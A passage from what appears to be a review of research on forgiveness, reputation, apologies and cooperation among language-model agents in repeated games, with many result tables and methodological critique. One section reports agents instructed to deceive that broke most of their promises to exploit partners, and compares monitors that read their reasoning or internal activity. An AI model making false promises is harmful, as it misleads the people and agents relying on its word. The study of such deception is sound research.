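| Claude 3 Haiku | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% | 4 → 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% | 4 → 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% | 4 → 6 |

The gap between Claude and Gemini is too wide to be due to chance. It is less clear whether forgiveness helped or hurt. The least forgiving model gained the most copies, but the most forgiving one also gained some, while the model in between lost some. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of their seven tournaments only once, and a change of one or two copies in a population of 20 could easily reverse in a second run.

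The rates also depend more on the setting than the table suggests. GPT-4o mini forgave 47.3% of the time here, but only 15.5% in a tournament against the classic strategies with the same chance of ending. This is probably because several classic strategies keep defecting once they have started, so the model often saw a record that gave it little reason to forgive. Pal and colleagues also note that, because the models saw the whole match, the percentages summarise past behaviour and are not a rule that the model applies after each outcome.

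In one tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros put a new random player into the population at every phase, and forgiveness rose from 15.5% to 23.4% for GPT-4o mini and from 3.4% to 11.0% for Gemini. They write that Gemini learned to forgive random defections. But the models had no memory beyond the current match, so they couldn't carry a lesson from one opponent to the next. The mix of opponents, or chance, must explain the rise.

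They also describe GPT-4o mini as persistently trusting when matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round. It did cooperate in about 96% of its moves, and Gemini's defectors eliminated it. But its forgiveness rate of 16.7% in that tournament is based on about six occasions, because nearly every match ended before the model could respond to a defection.

### Twenty-five models compared

Affonso's 2026 comparison covers far more models, including some that were at the frontier early that year. The models played ten-round games against programs such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always-defect, and the cheaper models also played one another. Affonso counts cooperation after any defection by the partner as forgiveness. The figures below combine four versions of the prisoner's dilemma with six other games, including public-goods games for several players.

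| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperated | Cooperates after partner defected | Partner defections faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B | 48.3% | 24.1% | 1,392 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 1,208 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 1,957 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 1,726 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 8.8% | 227 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | 2,370 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 248 |
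| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 179 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 181 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2,359 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 1,875 |

None of the 25 models cooperated more than a quarter of the time after a defection. The models with the highest rates were also among the weaker reciprocators, and their tolerance looks more like inconsistency than policy. The extreme case is Llama 3.3 70B, which cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation. It cooperated after 22.2% of defections, close to the 26% that Pal and colleagues measured for the same model, but in their experiment it always cooperated after mutual cooperation. The two studies differed in temperature (a setting for how random the answers are), in the amount of history and in some of the games, and any of these might explain the contrast.

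Affonso classifies some models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, as "strict reciprocators" and others, such as Gemini 3 Pro, as "grudge-holders". The evidence for separating these two models is very weak, because Affonso ran each frontier model only once in each pairing. Their percentages correspond to about eight cooperative moves out of 179 and five out of 181. GPT-4.1, at 1.5%, also meets the stated definition of a grudge-holder, but Affonso puts it in the other group. The difference between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash is much better supported, since Haiku cooperated about 120 times after defections and Flash about six times.

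A low forgiveness rate may be reasonable in these games. Some of the programs always defect, and the models knew that the game would end after ten rounds, which leaves little time for forgiveness in the later rounds to bring any benefit. Affonso argues that even rates of 4–9% keep a pair from getting stuck in mutual defection, but at 4.5%, a player waits 22 rounds on average before forgiving a partner who keeps defecting, more than twice the length of these games.

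Cooperation and forgiveness can move in opposite directions between model generations. From Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, the rate of cooperation after a partner cooperated rose from 12.5% to 83.6%, while the rate after a partner defected fell from 6.1% to 0.3%. Both cooperation and forgiveness fell in OpenAI's models, with forgiveness dropping from 18.3% for GPT-4o mini to 5.6% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 2.8% for GPT-5 Mini.

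### How people play, and whether models match them

The next table compares the models' results with the best human benchmark, the 2012 experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber. The model figures come from Pal and colleagues' two-round prompts. The figures for a first defection are from the case where the partner defects after a round of mutual cooperation. The figures for return to cooperation are from the case of two mutual defections in a row, the closest match to the human measure of how often players went back to cooperating after a breakdown. The human ranges are for payoffs that could support cooperation.

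| | Cooperates after a first defection | Returns to cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| People, one move in eight reversed | 63–77% | 18–33% |
| People, no errors | 13–42% | 6–28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 100% |

Because the prompts did not mention errors, the models are best compared with people in error-free games. None of the models behaved like these people, who let a fair number of first defections go unpunished but were seldom the first to cooperate again after cooperation had broken down. Claude and GPT-5 punished the first defection every time but were then readily the first to cooperate again. GPT-4o and Gemini were less forgiving than people in both situations, and Llama was more forgiving in both.

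People also became much more lenient when moves could go wrong, but none of the studies above flipped the models' moves, so there is no equivalent measurement for models. The closest evidence is Akata and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 resumed cooperating after a warning about mistakes. That result is consistent with the human pattern, but it covers only one old model.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people in games without noise. The human participants, from an earlier study by Montero-Porras and colleagues, cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners kept changing. Most of the models hardly reacted to the change of partners, and two, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini, cooperated more when partners changed. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions.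 The results are weak evidence about overall cooperation because there was only one run of 100 rounds per condition. They also don't show whether Qwen forgives, because its fixed partner never defected.

### Whether models are reciting a famous game

Any of these models may just be repeating a strategy from the literature. If so, we can learn little from its answers about how it treats partners in situations nobody has written about.

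Payne and Alloui-Cros reject this explanation for three reasons. Their models faced a combination of opponents and random match lengths that no earlier tournament had used. Models that had presumably read the same literature played very differently. The models' written justifications also often tracked what the opponent was doing. These points don't rule out recitation. Tit-for-tat needs no knowledge of the opponent, so a model can apply it from memory in any new tournament. Two models can also remember different parts of the same literature, or have had different fine-tuning.

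The justifications contain evidence for both sides. In one, Gemini recommends opening with cooperation because tit-for-tat has "proven to be highly effective", and describes the strategy as nice, retaliatory and forgiving, which is Axelrod's vocabulary. That advice is wrong for this match, which has a 75% chance of ending after each round. In another, Gemini makes a prediction that it could not have taken from the literature. It identifies that its opponent has been alternating between cooperation and defection, correctly predicts a defection next, and defects.

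Pal and colleagues disguised the game with the letters L and R, but this does little to prevent recitation, because the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 are as recognisable as the game's name. Their changes to the payoffs are a better test, because a model that was merely reciting would keep giving the famous answer when the new numbers made it a bad one. Claude did this, and kept choosing Forgiver at costs where any constant defector could exploit it, although a fixed disposition from fine-tuning would look the same. GPT-5, Gemini and GPT-4o changed their answers in the direction that theory predicts, which simple recitation doesn't explain.

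The two-round prompts provide another check on whether the models are repeating known strategies, because researchers have written much less about strategies with two rounds of memory. Neither Claude's nor Llama's two-round rule matches any of the five well-known strategies that Pal and colleagues list for comparison, though Llama's resembles tit-for-two-tats, so both models must have worked out at least part of their answers themselves. Claude's two-round rule was also much worse at recovering from a mistake than the familiar rule it gave for a single round.

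## Language models in long games and changing populations

When Pal and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4 two past rounds instead of one, its rule became much worse at recovering from a mistake. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of memory on a larger scale, with models that played for up to 500 rounds and could see between 0 and 80 of the most recent ones.

Seven open models each played copies of themselves in four games. The prisoner's dilemma used the donation form, in which a cooperator gives up 100 so that the other player gains 200. In a public goods game, three players each chose whether to put a point into a pool, which grew by half before all three shared it equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each named a number from 2 to 5. Both received the lower number, and whoever named it also took 2 points from the other. Cooperating meant naming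 5. The trust game paid 10 each for mutual cooperation and 4 each for mutual defection, but only one of the two players could gain by defecting against a cooperator.

The agents were prompted to maximise their long-run total and told that there was a 99% chance of another round. They wrote out their reasoning before each move. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible record grew longer. The table gives cooperation rates for some of these combinations, averaged over three runs.

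| Model and game | 0 rounds visible | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 99% | 92% | 36% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3% | 83% | 93% | 99% | 58% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveller's dilemma | 26% | 98% | 89% | 50% | 35% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust game | 5% | 100% | 98% | 92% | 90% | 98% |
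| Mistral-7B, trust game | 15% | 22% | 38% | 40% | 39% | 35% |

GPT-OSS-20B had the sharpest fall in the prisoner's dilemma, from 92.1% with two visible rounds to 20.6% with 80. Most of the drop had occurred by five rounds, so the problem hardly depends on very long memory. The 18 declines vary a lot in size. In the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B lost 85 percentage points between 2 and 80 rounds, while Mistral lost 3.

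### The settings that stayed cooperative

Liu and colleagues class the other ten combinations of model and game as immune. These are five of the seven models in the prisoner's dilemma, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen in the public goods game, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout in the traveller's dilemma, and Qwen in the trust game. Their stated criterion is at least 95% cooperation at every history length, but Qwen fell to 90% in the trust game, and Scout cooperated in under 1% of rounds in the traveller's dilemma when it could see only one round of history.

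Immunity mostly doesn't show forgiveness. In the prisoner's dilemma, the five immune models almost never defected once they could see at least one round, so their partners had almost nothing to forgive. Qwen's public goods games are more informative because about 2% of moves were defections and cooperation still survived. Qwen's reasoning after one defection was that contributing again "could signal to Player 3 that cooperation is possible".

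### Grudges, imitation or short-sightedness

A longer record could reduce cooperation in several ways. The models may keep retaliating for a partner's old defections as long as these remain in the record. They may imitate earlier moves, since language models tend to continue the pattern that fills the prompt. Or the record may lead them to reason less about future gains, which is the explanation Liu and colleagues favour.

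A grudge can produce the decline even if the player's rule never changes. Suppose two players cooperate while the visible record is clean and otherwise each toss a coin. After one defection, they need an unbroken run of mutual cooperation as long as the record before it is clean again. That takes 4 rounds on average if they see one round, 20 if they see two, 84 if they see three, and 1,364 if they see five, which is longer than the whole game. (This is only an illustration. GPT-OSS-20B ended up cooperating much less often than a coin toss would.)

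In the trust game, Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation.

| Model | 2 real rounds only | 80 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 51% | 10% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 3% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51% | 7% | 97% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45% | 2% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 35% | 45% |

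This rules out prompt length as the main cause, because a model that was merely confused by a long prompt would not have improved. It also suggests that grudges are not the whole explanation. An agent that sees only two rounds can't see old defections either, yet every model cooperated more when it also saw the invented rounds. A cooperative record evidently encourages cooperation, whether because the model copies it or because it gives the model good reason to trust its partner.

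The test cannot separate those two possibilities because the invented rounds changed both the agent's and its partner's past moves. A record in which only one of them had defected would help to separate them. In the traveller's dilemma, the researchers also tried an invented record that mixed cooperation with defection. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3% of the time given this record and 42% given a purely cooperative one, while Llama 3.3 70B and Scout cooperated fully given either record.

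**Training on forward-looking reasoning.** Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on 1,751 pieces of reasoning from the public goods game, chosen for their long-term focus. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma.

The researchers did not select the examples by the move they led to, but 98% of the forward-looking examples ended in cooperation, so Mistral may have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead. The traveller's dilemma is the best check on this, because its cooperative move had a different label from the one in the training examples. Mistral is therefore unlikely to have only memorised a label, but it could still have learned a general preference for cooperative moves.

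Cooperation also rose when Mistral could see only two rounds, from 38% to 92% in the trust game, so much of the improvement does not depend on long memory. Liu and colleagues did not report how the trained model plays against a constant defector, so its near-perfect cooperation could be forgiveness or indiscriminate cooperation that a defector would exploit.

In the last test, the agents had to give their moves without written reasoning. In the trust game with 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 7% of rounds with reasoning and in all of them without it. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning often makes the decline worse, and they highlight the game in which it did the most harm for each model.

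The full results are more mixed. Between 2 and 80 rounds, cooperation fell by more than ten percentage points in 16 combinations with written reasoning and in 11 without it. Even without written reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 97% to 25%. OpenAI built the GPT-OSS models to reason before answering, so asking for the move alone may not have stopped them from reasoning. In the public goods game, Gemma contributed in 53% of rounds with reasoning and never without it.

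So written reasoning cannot be the only cause of the decline. The test doesn't rule out imitation either, although a model should be able to copy patterns without reasoning. Several models played the same move in almost every round when they didn't reason, as copying would produce after a uniform start. Llama's record in the trust game without reasoning contained only cooperation, so copying it would have kept cooperation at 100%.

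Liu and colleagues also counted words in the models' reasoning. Defensive words such as "betray" and "risk" were about as common with 80 rounds as with two, but cooperative words became less common, falling by 57% for GPT-OSS-20B. They interpret this as a loss of cooperative intent rather than growing suspicion. But a model describing a record with little cooperation will use fewer cooperative words, so the drop could be a result of the breakdown in cooperation.

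Mixed groups give some direct evidence that the long record changes an agent's own behaviour. When one GPT-OSS-20B agent with a two-round memory played the public goods game with two that had an 80-round memory, it contributed 38% of the time and they contributed 5%. For Scout, the difference was less than one percentage point. The cause may well differ between models. Identifying it would require the rates at which each agent cooperated after being exploited and after mutual defection, as well as overall cooperation rates.

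### Reputation when partners change

A long record of one partner describes a player the agent will meet again. If partners change every round, the agent has to decide whether to cooperate with a player who defected against someone else. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two situations in the same four games, using six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

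The agents saw the last three rounds, and the game had an 80% chance of continuing. In one reputation condition, they saw their new partner's recent interactions. In another, they also saw the histories of that partner's earlier partners. The table scales average payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Condition | Average payoff |
|---|---|
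| Single round | 0.07 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Changing partners, with the partner's record | 0.32 |
| Changing partners, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 |

Reputation was much less effective than repeated play, and more information made it even less effective. In theory, a fuller record should help because it shows whether a defection was a justified punishment, something Anastassacos and colleagues' agents could not tell. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium when agents have the complete record and judge each other by standing, as contrite tit-for-tat does. The models evidently did not use the extra information this way.

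They defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, whatever the reason. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with changing partners did best when they saw two rounds, followed by four and then three, though the differences were small. With a fixed partner, the number of visible rounds made little difference within this narrow range.

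*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested how five small open models respond to an opponent's reputation in single rounds. Each opponent had a public score, which rose by one for every cooperative move and fell by one for every defection. The three models trained to reason at length cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring opponents than with low-scoring ones. For the two ordinary instruction-tuned models, the difference was 37 points. These models respond to reputation, but the score also falls when a defection is a justified punishment, so the results cannot show whether the models would excuse one.

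### Forgiving agents in a mixed group

Jung and colleagues also tested whether a few forgiving agents can keep a group cooperating. They formed groups of five copies of the same model, and every pair played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in each episode. Agents saw anonymous records from earlier episodes but could not tell which partner had done what.

In some groups, two of the five agents had instructions to be "resilient cooperators". They were to treat an occasional defection as a mistake, punish it briefly at most, and then try to restore cooperation. The table shows how their presence changed the behaviour of the other three.

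| Model | Type | Change in the others' cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +14 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +12 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +1 point |
| Gemma 3 12B | Instruction-tuned | −9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | −12 points |

Forgiving agents helped some groups and made others worse. The gains are also less impressive than they look, because half of each ordinary agent's matches were against resilient cooperators. An agent that merely reciprocates would cooperate more in those matches without treating anyone else differently. Jung and colleagues did not report what the resilient cooperators earned, so it is unclear whether forgiving benefited them.

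In a separate experiment, the models played 30 rounds against generous and extortionate programs. Qwen3-8B often defected after working out the expected payoff of only a single round. After the researchers reminded it that the best move in one round may not give the highest total score, the difference between its cooperation with generous and extortionate partners grew from 53 to 80 points.

Even with the reminder, Qwen still cooperated 91 percentage points less often after being exploited than after mutual cooperation, so its forgiveness rate was at most 9%. Looking further ahead can make a model more cooperative with partners who cooperate while leaving it just as quick to retaliate. Llama 3.1 8B instead cooperated 28 percentage points more often after being exploited than after mutual cooperation, and the reminder did not correct this.

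### Selection over generations

Tewolde and colleagues simulated users repeatedly switching to the models that earned the most. They started the six models at equal shares and let each model's share grow or shrink with its payoff for 1,000 steps. With repeated play, the average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.99 on their scale. In single-round games, selection removed most of the little cooperation there was.

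This is good evidence that cooperative models can survive selection when partners meet repeatedly, but weaker evidence about forgiving ones. Once the frequent defectors are gone, a model that never forgives earns the same as one that always forgives, because neither meets a defection. The simulation also added no new variants, so it could not show whether defectors would later return to exploit the more tolerant survivors, as they do in many evolutionary simulations.

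Other experiments let strategies change from one generation to the next. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and a randomly chosen recipient gets twice that amount. Donors saw information about the recipient's reputation. The higher-scoring half of the agents survived each generation, and newcomers wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors.

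*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which cooperation rose over ten generations among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those running GPT-4o and did not reliably rise among those running Gemini 1.5. All three models are now old. Selection may not have caused these trends. As Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge, a model that tends to make strategies more generous when rewriting them would raise cooperation even if survival were random. The market study therefore includes a comparison without selection, though in a different game.

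In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had models write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of choosing each move. The models described aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in words, and these descriptions became computer programs. The programs then competed in a population where newcomers tended to adopt strategies that had been successful.

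*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) extended this work to newer models and found that their bias towards cooperation persisted under selection in populations of 12. It also describes a later study by Willis and colleagues with hundreds of agents, in which newer models made outcomes worse. Population size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since theory suggests that larger populations favour generous strategies. The later study also spread strategies through a different process, cultural evolution.

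In these studies, a "cooperative" program is one that a model wrote when told to be cooperative. It might be always-cooperate or grim trigger. Because the strategies are written out in full, researchers could sort them by how they respond to a defection and see which kind survives.

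## Messages, apologies and bargaining between language models

A language model that makes a mistaken move can explain it in words as well as make up for it in later moves. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because they don't directly affect payoffs or commit the sender to anything. An agent that defected on purpose can send the same reassurance as one that did so by mistake, so messages can help agents forgive only if the recipients have reason to believe them.

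### How a message repairs a slip

Tirapongprasert and colleagues had copies of Gemma 3 12B play 30-round games with Axelrod's payoffs, and flipped a tenth of all moves. The prompts warned that either player might occasionally act unintentionally. Some agents had neutral instructions, benevolent agents were told to care about their partner's payoff as much as their own, and deceptive agents were allowed to mislead. Each pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without. In the games with messages, each agent wrote one sentence after choosing its move, and its partner read it before choosing its own next move.

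Without messages, neutral agents went back to cooperating after 9% of mutual defections (confidence interval 5–14%), compared with 22% with messages (18–27%). If the 9% is based on executed rather than intended moves, random flips alone would produce a rate at least that high.

Two agents escape mutual defection only if both cooperate in the same round. If each cooperated independently 9% of the time, this would happen about once in 123 rounds, or once in 21 at a rate of 22%. Messages can make it happen sooner by letting the agents choose the same round. In one game, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One of them wrote that it was defecting but hoped they could both cooperate "moving forward". Both cooperated in round 18, and cooperation mostly lasted until the end of the game.

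In a similar game without messages, one agent defected in round 6 to test its partner, and the two began retaliating out of step. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and they defected for the rest of the game.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues interpret the message in the first game as marking the defections as errors. But the message states a plan and doesn't mention an error. The plan may have been enough, since two agents that both prefer to cooperate again mainly need to agree on when.

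Even 22% is low, and the prompts may be part of the reason. They gave the chance of another round as 70%, although every game ran for 30 rounds. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat needs a chance of two thirds even without errors. A 70% chance is barely above that, so the agents had little reason to be patient.

### Deceptive agents in the same channel

Deceptive agents mostly promised to cooperate, whether or not they were about to do so. They broke 84% of their promises, compared with 1.1% for neutral agents and none for benevolent ones. A message from a deceptive agent removed only 0.02 bits of uncertainty about that agent's next move, compared with about half a bit for a neutral agent (a coin toss contains one bit).

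A classifier trained on the words of the deceptive agents' private reasoning did no better than chance at telling which promises they meant to keep. A second classifier, trained on the model's internal activity, separated the two kinds of promise perfectly. That result is less impressive because the researchers recorded the activity just as the model was declaring its move.

Deception did not benefit agents in the two-player game, where a partner can stop cooperating. The table shows the average payoff per round for the agent in each row when it plays the agent in each column. The figures appear to come from the games with messages.

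| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| **Deceptive** | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| **Benevolent** | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Tirapongprasert and colleagues used such payoffs in a model in which higher-scoring types of agent spread, and ran it on 2,000 resamplings of their games. Without messages, a population of neutral agents was stable in 86% of the samples and one of deceptive agents in 26%. With messages, deceptive agents died out and a benevolent population was stable in 70% of the samples.

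The payoffs suggest that the population analysis favours honest agents that retaliate, not necessarily forgiving ones. When benevolent and neutral agents met, the benevolent ones earned 2.34 and the neutral ones 1.84. With this payoff table, that gap means the benevolent agents exploited their partners more often than they were exploited, by about one round in ten. Deceptive agents had an edge of only 0.14 points over neutral ones. Benevolent agents intended to cooperate in just 33% of rounds, even with messages, and their play most resembled a harsh version of tit-for-tat. They had also been instructed to defend their score against exploitation, and evidently did.

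The advantage of honesty disappeared in a public goods game. Four agents shared a supply of apples, and in each round every agent either harvested or cleaned up pollution. Harvesters split the apples and cleaners got nothing, but at least two agents had to clean to stop pollution from building up and eventually destroying the supply. The table shows the payoffs per round when one deceptive agent joined three others.

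| Group | Messages | Deceptive agent | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| With three benevolent agents | No | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| With three benevolent agents | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| With three neutral agents | No | 3.92 | 2.03 |
| With three neutral agents | Yes | 7.87 | 1.21 |

The deceptive agent had pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. The other agents responded to the messages by cleaning in 71–78% of rounds instead of 62–63%. Every agent could see who had harvested in earlier rounds, so the lie was not well hidden. But the others could punish the cheat only by cleaning less, which would have left all of them with fewer apples. An agent that keeps cleaning after another breaks a pledge looks forgiving if one counts its moves, but it may just have no way to retaliate against one member of the group.

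Messages did not help honest groups in this game either. With messages, the total payoff of three neutral agents and one benevolent agent fell from 9.38 to 8.38 a round, because the agents cleaned more than they needed to and left apples unharvested.

### Steadier play and restored trust

Messages can raise cooperation without making agents more forgiving. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open models play ten-round games with and without a one-sentence message before each move. Across the prisoner's dilemma and three related games, an agent changed its move in 63.8% of rounds without messages and 18.9% with them. Joint cooperation and payoffs also rose with messages.

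Much of the switching between cooperation and defection in the games without messages was unrelated to retaliation. In Snowdrift, a relative of the prisoner's dilemma in which being exploited is better than mutual defection, 583 of 600 pairs of Qwen 2.5 7B agents changed their moves every round. In most of these pairs, both agents cooperated in one round and both defected in the next. Such a pair would get a perfect score for returning to cooperation after mutual defection, even though it also defects after every round of mutual cooperation. Messages that made the pair's moves steadier could lower this score while making the pair far more cooperative.

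The content of a message may matter less than one would expect. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) let pairs of agents exchange ordinary sentences or strings of numbers. In the last round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, DeepSeek-V3 agents with selfish instructions cooperated at least 88% of the time after exchanging numbers, but only 18% after exchanging sentences. GPT-4o cooperated more with sentences than with numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more with any kind of message than with none, even random numbers inserted by the researchers. Results from a single model, such as those of Tirapongprasert and colleagues, may therefore not hold for others.

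*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how models respond to a broken promise. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of several games. In each round, every agent made a private plan, announced a move, acted, and then rated its trust in the others from 1 to 5. When an agent didn't make the move it had announced, its private plan had usually described the deviation.

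One of the games was the diner's dilemma, in which everyone splits the bill equally and is therefore tempted to order the expensive meal. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 played together, both at first announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. Within a few rounds, both were truthfully announcing the expensive meal. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0 because they had come to trust each other's announcements, although neither had started ordering the cheap meal. A rise in stated trust is therefore poor evidence of forgiveness.

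Llama 4 Maverick had the opposite problem. A lone Llama agent among four Claude agents tended to order the cheap meal whenever the others announced they would, even though they kept ordering the expensive one. It averaged 0.02 points a round while the Claude agents averaged 2.62, and the gap lasted all ten rounds. Ordering the expensive meal every time would have earned it at least 2 points a round. Llama's moves were extremely tolerant, but Shi and colleagues think it was treating announcements as commitments, which would make its behavior closer to gullibility than to a forgiving policy.

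Some broken announcements hurt no one. In all-Llama groups, agents broke 98.4% of their announcements in this game, mostly by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one.

### Who apologises and who forgives

None of these experiments isolates apologies. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested four current models, each against a copy of itself. The researchers told both agents how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, and any agent that did wrote a message of up to 30 words. Both agents saw both decisions before choosing their next moves. In most trials, the prompt also described one earlier round and which agents had apologised after it.

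Agents received penalty points, so lower scores were better. In the standard version, each agent received 2 points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it received none and its partner received 10.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised after defecting and rarely did so after being exploited. When the prompt included an earlier round, the gap between these two apology rates was 95 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 97 for Gemini, but only 14 for Claude Opus 4.8. Mistral Large 3 apologised slightly more often after being exploited than after defecting, so its apologies do not indicate who was at fault.

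The next table shows what happened after one agent had exploited the other. Its last column is the forgiveness rate.

| Model | Did the offender apologise? | Offender then cooperates | Exploited agent then cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Yes | 0.48 | 0.21 |

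GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always cooperated after apologizing, but the copies they had exploited often retaliated. Gemini's exploited copies retaliated slightly more often than they forgave. Mistral's offenders defected again about half the time, and its exploited agents usually defected too.

However, Mistral's average combines very different results for different histories. When the prompt described only the exploitation, all 30 trials in which the first agent was the victim ended in mutual defection. When it also described an earlier round, both agents cooperated in 103 of 480 trials. Almost all of those 103 were among the 120 trials in which the earlier round had been mutual cooperation, so the two copies must have restored cooperation in roughly 85% of those 120. Mistral apparently forgave most first defections that followed mutual cooperation and almost no others.

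After mutual defection, GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always returned to cooperation. Claude cooperated in 79% of trials if it had apologised and 51% if it had not. But Mistral cooperated less often after an apology (49%) than without one (94%).

### Why these figures don't show that apologies work

The difference between Claude's two rows is consistent with apologies leading to forgiveness. But the agents chose when to apologise, so whatever prompted an apology may also have prompted cooperation.

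Claude agents that had been exploited were 30 percentage points more likely to cooperate if the offender had apologised, and offenders were 32 points more likely to cooperate if they had apologised. Apologising may have committed the offender to cooperating, but a friendlier history could equally have made both agents more cooperative. Claude's apologies did depend on history. After exploiting its partner, it apologised in about 70% of trials if both agents had apologised after the earlier round, and in 23% if only Claude had. That history was also in the prompt when the agents chose their next moves, so it could have affected those too.

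GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost never defected without apologising, so defections with and without an apology cannot be compared for these models. The experiment also had no version in which apologising was impossible. Pal and colleagues' results cannot provide that comparison, because their models, payoffs and prompts were all different. Any of these differences could explain why Claude Sonnet 4 never cooperated right after being exploited in their study, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 did so 46% of the time when it received no apology. Ufeoshi and colleagues describe their results as associations. To find out whether apologies matter, researchers would have to add or delete them at random while leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged.

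Some apparent refusals to forgive may come from confusion over the option labels. The prompts called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", and Claude sometimes proposed that both agents cooperate by choosing Option A. An agent that follows such a proposal counts as defecting even if it meant to cooperate.

Stated motives were poor predictors of behaviour. When offenders gave "repair trust" as their reason, both agents cooperated in the next round in about 74% of Claude's trials and 23% of Mistral's. *Persona Vectors in Games* reports a similar mismatch. In some of its scenarios, Qwen 2.5 7B had to decide how much of $100 to entrust to a partner who had earlier returned nothing. Steering the model towards forgiveness raised its forgiveness ratings, and it wrote more about rebuilding confidence, but it sent the partner less money, often around $30.

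### Adding compensation

Ufeoshi and colleagues then let agents back up an apology by taking over some of the partner's penalty points. The prompts for this test described no earlier round. The table covers 30 trials per model in which the first agent had exploited the second, and its last two columns include only trials in which an agent took over points.

| Model | Trials with a payment | Average payment | Offender then cooperates | Exploited agent then cooperates |
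|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

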